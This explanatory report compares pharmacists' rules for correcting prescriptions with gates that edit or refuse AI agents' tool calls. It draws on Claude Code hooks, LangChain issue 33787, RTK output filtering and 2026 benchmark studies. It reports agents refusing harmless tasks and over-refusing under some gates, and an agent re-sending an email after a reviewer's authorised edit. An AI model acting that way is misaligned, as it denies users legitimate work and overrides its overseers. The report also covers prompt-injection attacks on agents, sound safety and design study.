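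The states therefore decide what a pharmacist may change and may never change. Iowa's rule is one of the clearest (Iowa Legislature, 2025). With appropriate verification, a pharmacist may add information the patient provides, such as an address. After consulting the prescriber or their representative and documenting it, the pharmacist may change or add the drug's strength, dosage form, quantity, directions and date of issue, as well as the prescriber's address or DEA number. The pharmacist may never change the patient's name, the prescriber's name or signature, or the drug itself, except to substitute a generic version.

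A pharmacist may not change the patient or the drug, even if the prescriber agrees on the phone. This is probably because a prescription for another patient or drug is a new order, which the prescriber should write. A gate can treat some arguments the same way. It would refuse the call, even if somebody had supplied the right value, and have the agent issue a new call. The new call would go through every check, including any approval threshold that an edit might have bypassed.

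The states also differ over who may answer the pharmacist's question. Iowa accepts an answer from someone acting for the prescriber. The North Carolina Board of Pharmacy's *Pharmacist FAQs* require the pharmacist to speak directly to the practitioner, and DC Health's *Changes to CII Prescriptions* requires direct consultation and the prescriber's agreement. An operator must similarly decide who may answer a gate's questions. Tallam's Escalate, which can pass a decision to a more authorised agent, is closer to Iowa's approach. North Carolina's rule would require an answer from the person with authority over the action.

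North Carolina also limits how far a correction can go. A pharmacist who has spoken to the practitioner may change the quantity only together with the strength, and may not exceed the total dosage originally prescribed. Suppose the prescriber ordered 30 tablets of 10 mg and the pharmacy has only 5 mg tablets. The pharmacist could supply up to 60 of them, because

$$30 \times 10\text{ mg} = 60 \times 5\text{ mg} = 300\text{ mg}$$

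Software can easily enforce a limit like this. If a tool returns at most 100 records per request and an agent asks for 250, a gate could split the request into three without increasing the total number of records.

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *schedule II changes clarification letter* (2024) lists the patient's name and the drug's name among the items a pharmacist may change after consulting the prescriber. Iowa forbids both changes. Utah's wording may be a mistake, because the item about the drug's name makes an exception for generic substitution, and that exception would make more sense in a list of prohibited changes. A pharmacist who finds the wording strange can phone the regulator, but a gate would apply a mistake in its own rules to every tool call until somebody noticed.

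The rules on controlled drugs are also strict partly to prevent fraud, not only honest mistakes. The UK conditions begin with whether the prescription is genuine, and British Columbia runs a special programme for certain controlled drugs partly to prevent forgery. An operator worried about an agent's errors shouldn't assume that every restriction is there to prevent errors.

### Changing the treatment itself in Idaho

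Idaho gives pharmacists much more freedom. Pharmacists there decide whether an act falls within the practice of pharmacy by applying a general test in state law (Idaho Legislature, 2024). They check that no law expressly prohibits the act, that it fits their education, training and experience, and that it meets the standard of care expected of a reasonable colleague in a similar setting.

Idaho's House Bill 200 moved the pharmacy board's rules into statute with minor alterations, according to the Idaho Division of Occupational and Professional Licenses' *June 2025 Idaho State Newsletter* (2025). The current statute (Idaho Legislature) lets a pharmacist adapt a prescription by changing the dosage form if this is best for the patient and the new directions provide an equivalent amount of the drug. For example, a pharmacist could replace a 10 mg tablet with 5 ml of a liquid that contains 2 mg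 per ml. The statute also lets a pharmacist complete missing information "if there is evidence to support the change".

That last permission is far broader than the UK's. It doesn't require the prescription to state the same fact twice, and the clause doesn't specify what counts as evidence. A patient's previous prescription might be enough to fill in a missing strength, but it would be out of date if the doctor had meant to raise the dose.

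Under the earlier rules from the Idaho State Board of Pharmacy (2024), pharmacists had to document each adaptation in the patient's record, but the adaptation rule did not require them to notify the prescriber. They could also substitute another drug from the same therapeutic class if this lowered the patient's cost or the prescribed drug was in short supply. The main check was a disciplinary rule that made it unprofessional conduct to fail to confer with the prescriber "when necessary or appropriate".

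The board thus left pharmacists to judge when to ask, and could discipline those who judged badly. This arrangement is hard to transfer to a gate, because the risk of losing a licence gives a pharmacist a reason to call when in doubt, and software faces no such risk. Whoever builds the gate has to either turn "when necessary or appropriate" into conditions that a program can test, or trust a language model's judgement and check a sample of its decisions.

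The same rules let a prescriber deliberately omit the drug information and directions and indicate that the pharmacist should finalise the treatment plan. An operator could let an agent delegate choices in the same way, for instance by leaving a currency field blank for the gate to fill in from the customer's account. Because the agent had delegated the choice, the gate would not need to guess whether the agent had made a mistake.

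### Consent and notice in British Columbia

British Columbia allows changes of a similar size but places more duties on the pharmacist. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Health Professions and Occupations Act Bylaws* (2026), in force since 1 April 2026, let a pharmacist change a dose, formulation or regimen, renew a prescription, or substitute a drug from the same therapeutic class. The change must be intended to improve the treatment's outcome and be in the patient's best interest.

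British Columbia's standards allow pharmacists to do much more than correct slips. A pharmacist may, for example, change a dose because the patient's kidney function requires it. Under these standards, a pharmacist with enough information about the patient could have changed, without the doctor's approval, the blood-thinner doses that doctors left alone in the kidney disease study.

The bylaws compensate by requiring the pharmacist to obtain the patient's informed consent before making the change. After dispensing, the pharmacist must notify the prescriber, if available, "as soon as reasonably possible", and also the patient's primary care provider if that is someone else. An older version of the criteria from the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, quoted in its *PRP INSIGHTS*, added "preferably within 24 hours of dispensing". The pharmacist also assumes liability for the change.

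In the terms used for gates, this is a disclosed edit, except that the patient has agreed to it beforehand. British Columbia's pharmacists need the patient's consent but don't have to ask the prescriber. Similarly, Dutch pharmacists in practice often spoke to the patient and not to the doctor.

The bylaws set a stricter test than Idaho's for incomplete or ambiguous prescriptions. The pharmacist may decide the dose, quantity, formulation or regimen only if consulting the patient and reviewing the patient's records makes the intended treatment clear. In the refund case, the gate would have to check the shop's records and ask someone who knows what the customer returned. This would probably catch a partial return that the UK test would miss, but it would take longer.

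The pharmacist has to record the reason for each change. Under the previous policy, the BC Pharmacy Association's *Scope of Practice Round-up* (2025) told pharmacists that a code such as "dose change" was not a sufficient reason, and that they had to record the details they had considered about the patient and the drug. A gate's log entry that read only "amount corrected" would be insufficient by the same standard.

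British Columbia also has an unusual rule that an adaptation does not cancel, replace or modify the prescription as the practitioner issued it. Another pharmacist may adapt the original prescription again, but may not adapt the adaptation. The new pharmacist normally has to notify the one who made the last change, unless both work at the same pharmacy.

Tallam's Modify does the opposite by returning the rewritten action to the agent as though it were the original. Suppose one gate converts a refund from cents to whole units, and a second gate, which receives only the converted amount, divides by 100 again. The customer would get 0.89, a hundredth of the correct refund. If both gates had to start from the agent's original call and had access to earlier edits, the second would have the information it needed to avoid the error.

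The bylaws give pharmacists less freedom with dangerous drugs. With narcotics and similar drugs, a pharmacist may still change the dose, formulation or regimen, but may not dispense more than the prescribed quantity or substitute another drug. Pharmacists may not adapt prescriptions for cancer chemotherapy at all. The Japanese audit of oral cancer drugs somewhat supports this ban, because hospitals left many of the questioned prescriptions unchanged.

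A prescriber can also forbid changes to a particular prescription by handwriting "do not renew/adapt" on it. A pre-stamped notice doesn't count, and on an electronically produced prescription the prescriber must sign or initial beside the words. These requirements prevent prescribers from opting out of every adaptation by default. An agent could attach a similar instruction to every call without effort, so the instruction would mean more if only the principal could give it.

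### Writing a similar rule for a tool call

A rule for a gate could depend on the same factors as the pharmacy rules: which argument the edit would change, whether the intended value is clear, how much harm the tool can do, and who must be told. The table applies these factors to four common arguments. Applying them to agents is an inference from the pharmacy rules, not an established standard.

| Argument | When the gate may edit it alone | What the gate does otherwise | Record and notice | Closest pharmacy rule |
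|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format, such as the layout of a date | The value has only one sensible reading, and the tool's documentation specifies the layout | Returns the call to the agent with the expected layout | Log both versions | UK correction of typographical errors |
| Amount | An independent record confirms the figure, no other record conflicts with it, and it is no higher than the agent's figure | Returns the call with a reason, or asks a person if the sum is above a set limit | Log both figures and the record used, and tell the agent | UK quantities in words and figures; British Columbia's limit on narcotics |
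| File path | The tool only reads files, and just one existing file fits the agent's description | Returns the call with the possible files, and never edits the path of a file to be deleted or overwritten | Log both paths, and tell the agent which file it received | British Columbia's rules on ambiguous prescriptions and on chemotherapy |
| Recipient | Never | Refuses the call until the principal confirms the recipient and the agent makes a new call | Log the refusal and the principal's answer | Iowa's ban on changing the patient's name |

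Under the first row, a gate could rewrite 03/14/2026 as 03-14-2026, because 14 can only be the day. It could not make the same edit to 03/04/2026 if the agent might have put the day first, because the correctly formatted date could still be wrong by a month.

For the refund, the second row would allow a change from 8,900 to 89.00 if the order record showed that price and nothing contradicted it. If the warehouse had recorded the return of one item worth 40.00, the records would conflict and the gate would send the call back. The result depends on which records the operator connects to the gate, because without the warehouse's records it would detect no conflict and would overpay. The ceiling on the amount wouldn't prevent the overpayment, because 89.00 is far below the agent's figure.

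Like Iowa's stricter rule, the ban on editing recipients requires the gate to ask even about an obvious typo, such as "gmial.com" for "gmail.com". An operator could reasonably make an exception for such typos, since UK pharmacists may correct a spelling mistake when the intention is clear. But if the agent also got the name before the @ sign wrong, the corrected address may belong to a stranger, and the gate can't recall the email. Asking one extra question avoids that risk.

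The law sorts dangerous drugs into schedules that every pharmacist in the country shares, but each operator would have to classify its own tools. An argument's name is a poor guide to its danger, because an "amount" might set how much money leaves an account or how many search results come back. The rule therefore has to depend on both the tool and the argument.

British Columbia's practice of notifying the prescriber afterwards may also protect an agent's principals less well than it protects patients. A patient takes a month's supply of tablets gradually, so a doctor who objects the next day can still stop most of the treatment. A bank transfer or file deletion takes full effect at once, and a later notice helps only if someone can reverse it. An operator who wants to rely on disclosed edits could therefore delay such actions briefly or keep a copy of whatever the agent is about to change.

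## What happens when an agent's tool call is edited and the agent is not told?

The language model inside an agent doesn't remember its last action. Before each step, the agent's software gives the model a written record of the user's instruction, the tool calls so far and what each tool returned. The model chooses the next call from that record:

$$a_{t+1} = \pi(u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$$

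Here $\pi$ is the model, $u$ is the instruction and $o_i$ is the result of call $a_i$.

Suppose a gate replaces the agent's call $a_t$ with $a'_t$, and the tool returns $o'_t$. If the gate hides the edit, the software can store $(a_t, o'_t)$, which pairs the agent's original call with the result of a call it never made. It can instead store $(a'_t, o'_t)$, as Tallam's Modify does. That record is accurate about what ran but attributes the gate's call to the agent.

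In the refund example, the gate changes 8,900 to 89.00. If the record keeps the original call and the tool returns only "Refund complete", the agent will probably tell the customer to expect 8,900. If the tool returns "Refunded 89.00", the agent sees an amount that doesn't match its call, with no explanation. It might decide that the refund was only partial and issue another for the missing 8,811. If the record contains the edited call instead, the agent will give the customer the right figure.

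Overwriting the call works less well when the edit differs from what someone asked for. Suppose the customer wants 120.00, including postage, and the gate lowers the agent's refund to the 89.00 paid for the goods. The record shows that the agent requested 89.00, so the agent may take this for its own mistake and request 120.00 again. A gate that checks each call separately would lower the second request too, and the customer would receive two refunds totaling 178.00.

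Something similar can happen in medicine. A doctor prescribes 10 mg of a blood pressure drug, and a pharmacist supplies 5 mg without telling the doctor. At the next visit the patient's blood pressure is still high, so the doctor concludes that 10 mg is too little and prescribes 20 mg, which is four times what the patient has been taking. But the doctor can remember prescribing 10 mg, and could discover the substitution if the patient brought in the box. An agent usually has only the record, and if the gate has overwritten its call, the agent will see nothing unfamiliar there.

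### How Claude Code lets a developer disclose an edit

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single field can turn a silent edit into a disclosed one. Developers can attach hooks, which are their own programs that Claude Code runs at fixed points. A PreToolUse hook runs after the model, Claude, writes a tool call and before the call executes, so it can control whether the call goes ahead. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes what the hook can return.

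| Field | What it does | Who receives the text |
|---|---|---|
| updatedInput | Replaces the call's arguments | Nobody, unless the hook also asks the user to confirm the new version |
| permissionDecisionReason, with "deny" | Explains why the call did not run | Claude |
| permissionDecisionReason, with "ask" | Explains why the user has to confirm | The user |
| permissionDecisionReason, with "allow" | Explains why the call may run | Nobody, unless someone opens the debug log |
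| additionalContext | Adds a note next to the tool's result | Claude |
| systemMessage | Gives a warning | The user |

It is easy to hide an edit by accident. A developer who has written hooks that deny calls knows that Claude receives the reason. If the developer then writes a hook that edits a call and allows it, and puts the explanation in the same field, the explanation goes only to the debug log. To disclose the refund edit, the hook would have to return something like this:

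```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "allow",
    "updatedInput": { "order": "A-1042", "amount": 89.00 },
    "additionalContext": "The refund ran with 89.00, the total paid, not 8,900."
  }
}
```

The hook has to repeat the order number because updatedInput replaces all the arguments. Without the additionalContext line, the refund would be the same, but Claude wouldn't be told about the edit. Without the "allow" line, Claude Code's auto mode could deny the call, because the hook changed it after a safety review. The additionalContext note reaches Claude only with the tool's result, so a developer who wants Claude to have a chance to object before the call runs has to deny it and give a reason.

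Anthropic recommends writing the note as factual statements rather than commands. Text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Claude may then show the note to the user instead of treating it as information.

Some uses of updatedInput don't override anything the agent decided. When Claude asks the user a multiple-choice question through a tool, it leaves the answers field empty, and a hook can fill in the user's choice. Idaho similarly let doctors leave parts of a prescription blank for the pharmacist to complete.

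Claude Code also changes some arguments itself. It expands a shortened file path into the full one before hooks run, which doesn't change the meaning. If Claude requests too long a time limit for a shell command, Claude Code lowers it to the maximum instead of rejecting the call. An agent that didn't know about the lower limit might think it had allowed a build an hour and, when the build was cut off much sooner, conclude that it was stuck.

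Silent edits also make it harder to notice when the hook making them fails. By default, if a hook crashes, Claude Code usually runs the call anyway, though developers can set the hook to block the call instead. If a hook has been converting an agent's amounts from cents and then crashes, the agent will still send the next amount in cents, and the customer will get 8,900 instead of 89.

### LangChain issue 33787: an edited email and a second attempt

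LangChain is an open-source framework for building agents. One of its components, HumanInTheLoopMiddleware, holds calls to chosen tools until a person approves, edits or rejects them. lesong36, in *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, LangChain issue 33787 of November 2025, posted a short test program and the record it produced:

1. The user asks the agent to read an email, and to send another with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello".
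2. The agent reads the email. It then proposes to read the same email again and to send the new one. LangChain allows the reading and holds the sending for review.
3. The reviewer chooses "edit" and changes the recipient, the subject (to "this is a test") and the body (to "don't reply"). The reviewer also attaches a message asking the agent to drop the original call.
4. LangChain runs the edited call, and the tool confirms that the email went out. The record shows the edited subject and body in the agent's own message. The reviewer's attached message does not appear in it.
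5. The agent proposes to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello".

Nobody received a duplicate email, because the email tool was a stand-in that only returned a confirmation. LangChain would have held the second call for review too. But the reviewer had to reject an email they thought they had already replaced.

The agent's second attempt makes sense because the user had asked for one email and the record showed the agent sending a different one, so the request still looked unfulfilled. Nothing in the record showed that a person with authority over the agent had wanted the change. lesong36 took "edit" to mean that the new call replaced the old one in every respect, including as the agent's goal, but LangChain had replaced only the call and left the user's original instruction as the only statement of the goal.

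The hidden edit may not explain the second email, however. In step 2 the agent reread an email it had just read, and nobody had edited that call. The test was also only one run of one model, gpt-5-nano, a small model that may have been prone to repeating itself. The hidden edit is still the better explanation, because in the second email the agent went back to the user's exact subject and body instead of repeating the call in its record.

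A second user, hopegood, reported the same problem in LangChain issue 33784. After hopegood asked an agent for the weather in Fuzhou and the sum of five and five, then edited a tool's argument, the model called the tool again with the original argument. The report doesn't include a record of the messages, so we can't check what the model had been shown.

### How LangChain came to disclose the edit

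Telling the model about the edit was harder than adding a sentence. zhangzhefang-github (2025), an outside contributor, proposed a fix in LangChain pull request 33789 and had to revise it repeatedly. The first version made sure the edited call was saved in the record. This could not have been enough for lesong36's case, where the record already contained the edited call. The next versions added a note before the tool ran and a reminder after it.

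Some models still repeated the original call. The contributor zhangzhefang-github named llama-3.3-70b and gpt-3.5-turbo, and responded with a reminder that began "IMPORTANT - DO NOT IGNORE" and declared the task complete. With this wording, llama-3.3-70b made no further attempts in the contributor's tests. But Anthropic warns against this commanding style for Claude, and the reminder describes the call as successful, which would be false if the tool had returned an error.

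The note's position caused another problem. OpenAI's interface requires a tool's result to directly follow the message containing the call, so it rejected records with a separate note in between. The contributor moved the note into the agent's own message. The interface accepted this, but the record now attributed something else to the agent that it hadn't written. A later revision added separators and a label to stop the model from mistaking the note for its own words.

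The LangChain maintainer Sydney Runkle agreed that it was hard to give the model enough context about a manual edit, and called this "a super tricky problem to solve". But Runkle did not want to over-engineer the hidden prompts.

By late November 2026 LangChain had adopted a different design. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* shows the note that the model now receives by default before the tool's result. The note says that a human reviewer replaced the call and that "the call recorded in your message is the one you produced". It also says that the change was authorised, tells the model not to issue the original call again, and lists the tool and arguments that ran.

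In the notation above, the record changes from $(a_t', o_t')$ to $(a_t, n, o_t')$, where $n$ is the note. The agent's message contains what the agent wrote, and the note explains why the result differs from it. The signed corrections on UK controlled-drug prescriptions leave a similar record.

The note marks the change as authorised but has no place for a reason. If an agent learns its email went to a different address, it can report the right address to the user. But it can't tell whether the reviewer was fixing a typo or had decided that the first recipient should never get emails of this kind, and the two reasons have different implications for the next email.

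Developers can reword or remove the note. It is on by default in the Python version, according to LangChain's reference page *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*. The JavaScript version of LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the note only for a mode that pauses once for each call, which isn't yet the default. A Python team and a JavaScript team that both use LangChain's standard settings may therefore tell their agents different things after the same edit.

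LangChain still advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. The advice is sensible for this software, but it means that editing is least reliable when the agent's call is furthest from what the reviewer wants. In those cases, the reviewer can reject the call and explain why. LangChain's new per-call mode also prevents an edit from switching to another tool, much as Iowa's rule prevents a pharmacist from switching to another drug.

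LangChain's fourth option, "respond", can mislead an agent even when nobody edits its tool call. The reviewer writes a reply, and the agent receives it as the result of a successful call. The option is meant for tools whose only purpose is to ask a person something. If a reviewer used it to refuse a file deletion, the agent would receive the refusal marked as a success and might continue as if the file were gone. LangChain warns against this use.

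### RTK: hiding the edit on purpose

LangChain's users regarded the agent's ignorance as a bug, but it is part of the design of RTK (Rust Token Killer). Coding agents work largely through shell commands, typed instructions such as "git status", which lists a project's changed files. The output can run to thousands of lines, and developers pay for each token, or small chunk of text, that the language model reads. RTK shortens the output before the agent gets it.

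RTK's *LLM Agent Hooks* describes what happens when an agent issues "cargo test --nocapture", a command that runs a project's tests. A hook intercepts the call, extracts the command, looks it up in RTK's list of patterns and returns "rtk cargo test --nocapture" to replace it. The agent's software runs the new command. RTK then runs the tests and filters their output, and only the filtered text goes into the record.

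In Claude Code, RTK uses a PreToolUse hook to rewrite the agent's commands. According to RTK, Claude "never sees the rewrite" and just gets compressed output. The record therefore pairs the agent's original command with the output of RTK's version, $(a_t, o'_t)$. The developer who installed RTK knows about the rewriting, so it is hidden only from the agent.

RTK is a useful case here because its edit is supposed to leave the agent's action alone and change only what the agent learns from it. RTK does not correct mistakes, and the agent's command had nothing wrong with it.

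Many developers evidently find the trade-off worthwhile. An outside review, pantheon-org's *rtk*, recorded that RTK had 20,700 GitHub stars (a kind of public bookmark) by 8 April 2026. According to RTK's own figures, it removes 60 to 90 per cent of the tokens in the output of common development commands, and about 80 per cent over a 30-minute Claude Code session. For example, if 500 tests pass and one fails, the agent needs the details of the failure but not the 500 lines of passes.

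The savings are estimates. As pantheon-org found in the source code, RTK divides the number of characters by four and rounds up:

$$\text{estimated tokens} = \left\lceil \frac{\text{characters}}{4} \right\rceil$$

If RTK cuts an output from 10,000 characters to 1,000, that counts as a fall from 2,500 tokens to 250, or 90 per cent. But the remaining text may have more tokens per character than the text removed, since file names and error codes often take more tokens per character than ordinary words. If the remaining 1,000 characters took 400 tokens, the saving would be 84 per cent. The estimate is crude, but errors of this size wouldn't change many developers' minds.

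Counting tokens also does little to reveal whether the filter removes things that the agent needs. Suppose it saves a share $s$ of an output of $N$ tokens, and with probability $p$ the agent has to fetch the full version afterwards. The expected cost is

$$(1 - s)N + pN$$

which is below $N$ as long as $p < s$. With a saving of 90 per cent, RTK would still reduce the token count if the agent had to repeat eight commands out of ten. And an agent that needs the missing text but doesn't realise it will not repeat the command at all, so on this measure the worst failures look like pure savings.

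RTK shortens output by filtering, grouping, truncating and removing duplicates, and each of these can drop information the agent needs. Suppose an agent searches a project for the code that issues refunds, and RTK shortens a file path to its last part, "issue.ts". If two folders contain a file with that name, the agent may change the wrong one. If the agent knew the path had been shortened, it could ask for the full path.

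Or suppose the agent pipes the output of one command into a second program. The second program may search for lines that the filter has removed or reformatted, and return nothing. An empty search result is normal, so the agent would conclude that the project contains no such lines and would have no reason to look again.

It would be worse if a filter made a failure look like a success. When a developer uploads work with "git push", the server can reject it because a colleague has uploaded something newer. If the filter shortened that rejection to the same line it uses for a successful upload, the agent would tell the user that the work was on the server. These constructed examples show how shortening can go wrong, but not how often RTK makes such mistakes.

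RTK has a more open version of the same edit for Windsurf, another coding tool, because Windsurf's hooks can block a command but can't rewrite it. RTK instead installs written instructions for the agent to put "rtk" in front of its own commands. The agent then writes "rtk git status" itself, and the record contains the command that ran. The filter can still drop a file path, but an agent that gets a strange result can try the command again without the prefix.

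A written rule is less reliable than a hook, because an agent can forget or ignore the rule, whereas a hook catches every matching command. But both apply the same filter and differ mainly in whether the agent knows about it. Giving one model the same tasks under both arrangements would test fairly directly what harm hiding an edit does.

### Was the edit wrong, or was it hidden?

When an edited call leads to harm, it helps to ask whether a perfect edit would have prevented it, and whether telling the agent would have. The answers vary by case.

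| Case | Would a perfect edit have prevented the harm? | Would telling the agent have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to send the original email after an edit (LangChain issue 33787) | No, the reviewer already had the email they wanted | Probably, though some models repeated a call even after a note |
| Search loses the full file path (constructed) | Yes | Probably, because the agent can search again without the filter |
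| Piped command returns nothing (constructed) | Yes | Only if the note makes the agent doubt an ordinary-looking answer |
| Rejected upload appears as a success (constructed) | Yes | Only if the agent checks with the server |
| Gate refunds 89.00 when the shop owed 40.00 | Yes | No, the money has gone, though the agent could report the overpayment |

The LangChain case is the clearest evidence that hiding an edit can do harm by itself. The reviewer chose the new email and LangChain sent it correctly. The trouble began only when the agent read a record that didn't explain the change, so a better edit would not have helped. Testing whether a gate's edits are right is therefore not enough, because even if every edit is right, hiding them could still lead agents to repeat work or misinform users.

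In the RTK examples, the filter first removes something important, and the agent then loses its best chance of noticing because it isn't told. A general notice at the start of a session that a filter may shorten any output would use few tokens, but the agent still wouldn't know which results to doubt. A marker on each shortened result, with the command for retrieving the full text, would be more useful but would use up some of the tokens the filter saves.

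These reports don't show how often hidden edits cause problems. People file bug reports when something goes wrong, so cases where an agent continues smoothly after an edit go unreported. The two LangChain issues came from users of early 1.0 versions, and the models that zhangzhefang-github found most stubborn were old even then. Newer models may handle an unexplained result better, or they may do worse after a hidden edit because they are quicker to notice that a request is unfulfilled and more persistent in completing it.

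## Do agents recover when a gate refuses the action and explains why?

A silent edit can leave an agent with a record that doesn't explain what happened. If the gate instead refuses the call and gives a reason, the record is accurate and the call has no effect on the outside world, but the agent still has to find a better call. It can use its record and tools to do this, and sometimes it can ask a user.

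In 2026, several research groups measured how well agents recover when a gate refuses an action and explains why. Some tested attacks as well as mistakes. The attack results are useful here when the agent has a legitimate task to return to.

### Refusing an action without ending the task

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that gives one of three answers to a proposed action. "Proceed" lets the action run. "Update" withholds it and gives the agent a written analysis, and the agent then drafts a new plan and call. "Refuse" ends the task, and the agent has to explain to the user why it can't comply. The gate, a small language model, decides between updating and refusing. It also checks each revised call, and the run ends if the agent uses up three updates without approval.

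When the gate refuses a call, the agent receives a message that repeats the call, gives the gate's analysis and lists the tools the agent has already used. The analysis covers what the user wanted, where the agent's reasoning went wrong and whether the action serves the user's goal.

Sun and colleagues tested four agents (Qwen3-32B, Kimi-2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) on Agent Security Bench, which pairs 51 ordinary tasks with 40 malicious instructions. They placed the malicious instruction in either the user's request or a tool's output. A good agent ignores that instruction and finishes the ordinary task. The table averages the results over the four agents and both placements.

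| Gate | Attack succeeded | Agent finished the ordinary task | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| The language model before special training | 5% | 26% | 57% |
| The same model after training | 10% | 69% | 20% |

Both versions of the gate gave the agent written feedback. The untrained version stopped more attacks, but it tended to refuse the whole task, so agents had little chance to use the feedback and finished no more work than they did without a gate. Training made the model choose "update" more often.

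Some older gates only flag an action as unsafe. For these, the researchers wrote a message that tells the agent to decide whether to refuse or revise. The outcome then depended heavily on the agent. When the gate was TS-Guard and the attack was in a tool's output, Qwen3-32B refused 95 per cent of the time and finished fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, while GPT-5.1 refused 5 per cent of the time and finished 52 per cent.

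Agents seldom got stuck in a loop with the trained gate. The gate approved or refused the very next proposal after 93 per cent of updates, and only 2.5 per cent of updates ended at the limit. However, the gate also lowered the agents' scores on the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, another benchmark, by 8 to 14 points, mainly because the agents now refused between one in eight and one in five of these tasks.

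An agent under attack is better placed to recover than one that has made an honest mistake, because the correct goal is still in its record. If the gate explains that an instruction came from a web page, the agent can return to the user's request. An agent that has refunded the wrong amount may have no correct figure in its record. The experiment also lacks a version of the trained gate that blocks the same actions without giving a reason, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the block.

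### What a reason adds to a refusal

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. Its gate checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The policy requires, for example, that an order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed the exact change. The researchers used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions.

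| | No gate | Refusal only | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls blocked | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out properly | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

In the "refusal only" condition, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the last condition, it also received the names of the broken rules and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

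Agents recovered more often when the gate explained its refusal, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100. They also repeated refused actions less often. The 2-billion-parameter model proposed each refused action 1.9 times on average after a bare refusal, and 1.4 times when it got a reason. The gate blocked every forbidden call with or without a reason.

The effect on task completion is less certain. Adding a reason to the refusal raised completion by 2 percentage points, which could well be due to chance. Compared with no gate, a bare refusal lowered completion by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A refusal with a reason lowered it by 1.8 points, which might be due to chance.

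The recovery rate of 9.1 per cent understates how often agents respond correctly to a refusal, because an action counts as recovered only if the agent meets the missing requirement and then carries the action out. If an agent tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket, is refused and tells the customer that the airline doesn't allow it, the agent has done the right thing, but the action doesn't count as recovered.

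The largest model did worse with reasons, completing 71.2 per cent of tasks against 75.9 per cent with bare refusals. The reasons are unlikely to have caused the drop, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only with bare refusals, it was never refused in the run with reasons. Each model attempted each task once per condition, and the simulated customers' replies varied. This randomness could also account for some of the 2 to 6 points that the other four models gained with reasons.

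For an explanation to help, the agent must also be able to fix the problem. On DTap, a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but gave them no permission to change anything and no way to get it. The gate, which explained its refusals, cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of those tasks required a change that the agents couldn't get permission to make.

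### When the reason is wrong or irrelevant

The strongest evidence against relying on explanations comes from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Their gate uses a language model to predict the outcome of a proposed action. If the prediction is bad enough, the gate blocks the action and returns the prediction, and the agent proposes something else. The researchers tampered with these predictions. The results below are for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital office work, with both scores out of 100.

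| What the agent received | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The model's prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The prediction with its meaning inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| The result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent scored higher on safety with irrelevant text than with a real prediction. The safety score deducts points for breaking rules, so an agent that does very little scores well. The real prediction raised task completion by about 10 points but did not improve safety. This fits the LEANGUARD results, in which blocking the call prevented the violation and the reason helped the agent continue its task. An operator who tracked only violations might therefore not notice that a gate's explanations were useless.

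The collapse in task completion under inverted predictions may come as much from the gate's wrong decisions as from a misled agent. The gate decides using the altered prediction, so inverting it could also cause the gate to block safe actions and allow risky ones.

A confused explanation for a refusal may harm an agent's work more than it would a doctor's. A doctor who heard an irrelevant reason from a pharmacist would probably ask what the pharmacist meant, but the agents in this experiment could only propose another action and wait for the next verdict.

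Accurate feedback was not enough either. In the trial-run condition, the researchers executed the proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported what it did. The agent scored slightly lower on both measures than it did with predictions, even though a trial run should be more reliable. This may be because the predictions also warned about dangers later in the task, whereas a trial run covers only the next step. An agent can be correctly told that a step is harmless and still break a rule later. Zhao and colleagues also describe an agent that received a forecast of zero risk and ran its action without further checks.

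Results varied across models and settings. On HarnessAudit, the normal gate raised the safety scores of all four models tested by 3 to 10 points, but lowered task completion for three of them. On IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks for robots, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three. When the gate blocked nothing and agents could choose whether to consult the predictions, they changed their planned action after most consultations on HarnessAudit, but their safety scores moved by only −3.4 to +2.6 points.

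### Retry limits, and mistakes the gate doesn't catch

In GuardianAgentBench, the agent gets two retries before the gate alerts a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether each call's arguments are invalid or don't fit the context, whether the agent should have used another tool first, and whether the call is redundant. The second check addresses missing calls, because the feedback can tell the agent which tool to run first.

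Naik and colleagues first ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 580 scenarios without the gate, and it passed 429 and failed 151. With the gate, 30 of the failures became passes and 2 of the passes became failures. Agents vary from run to run, so some results would change on any rerun, but chance alone should produce about as many losses as gains. Most of the net gain of 28 is therefore probably due to the gate.

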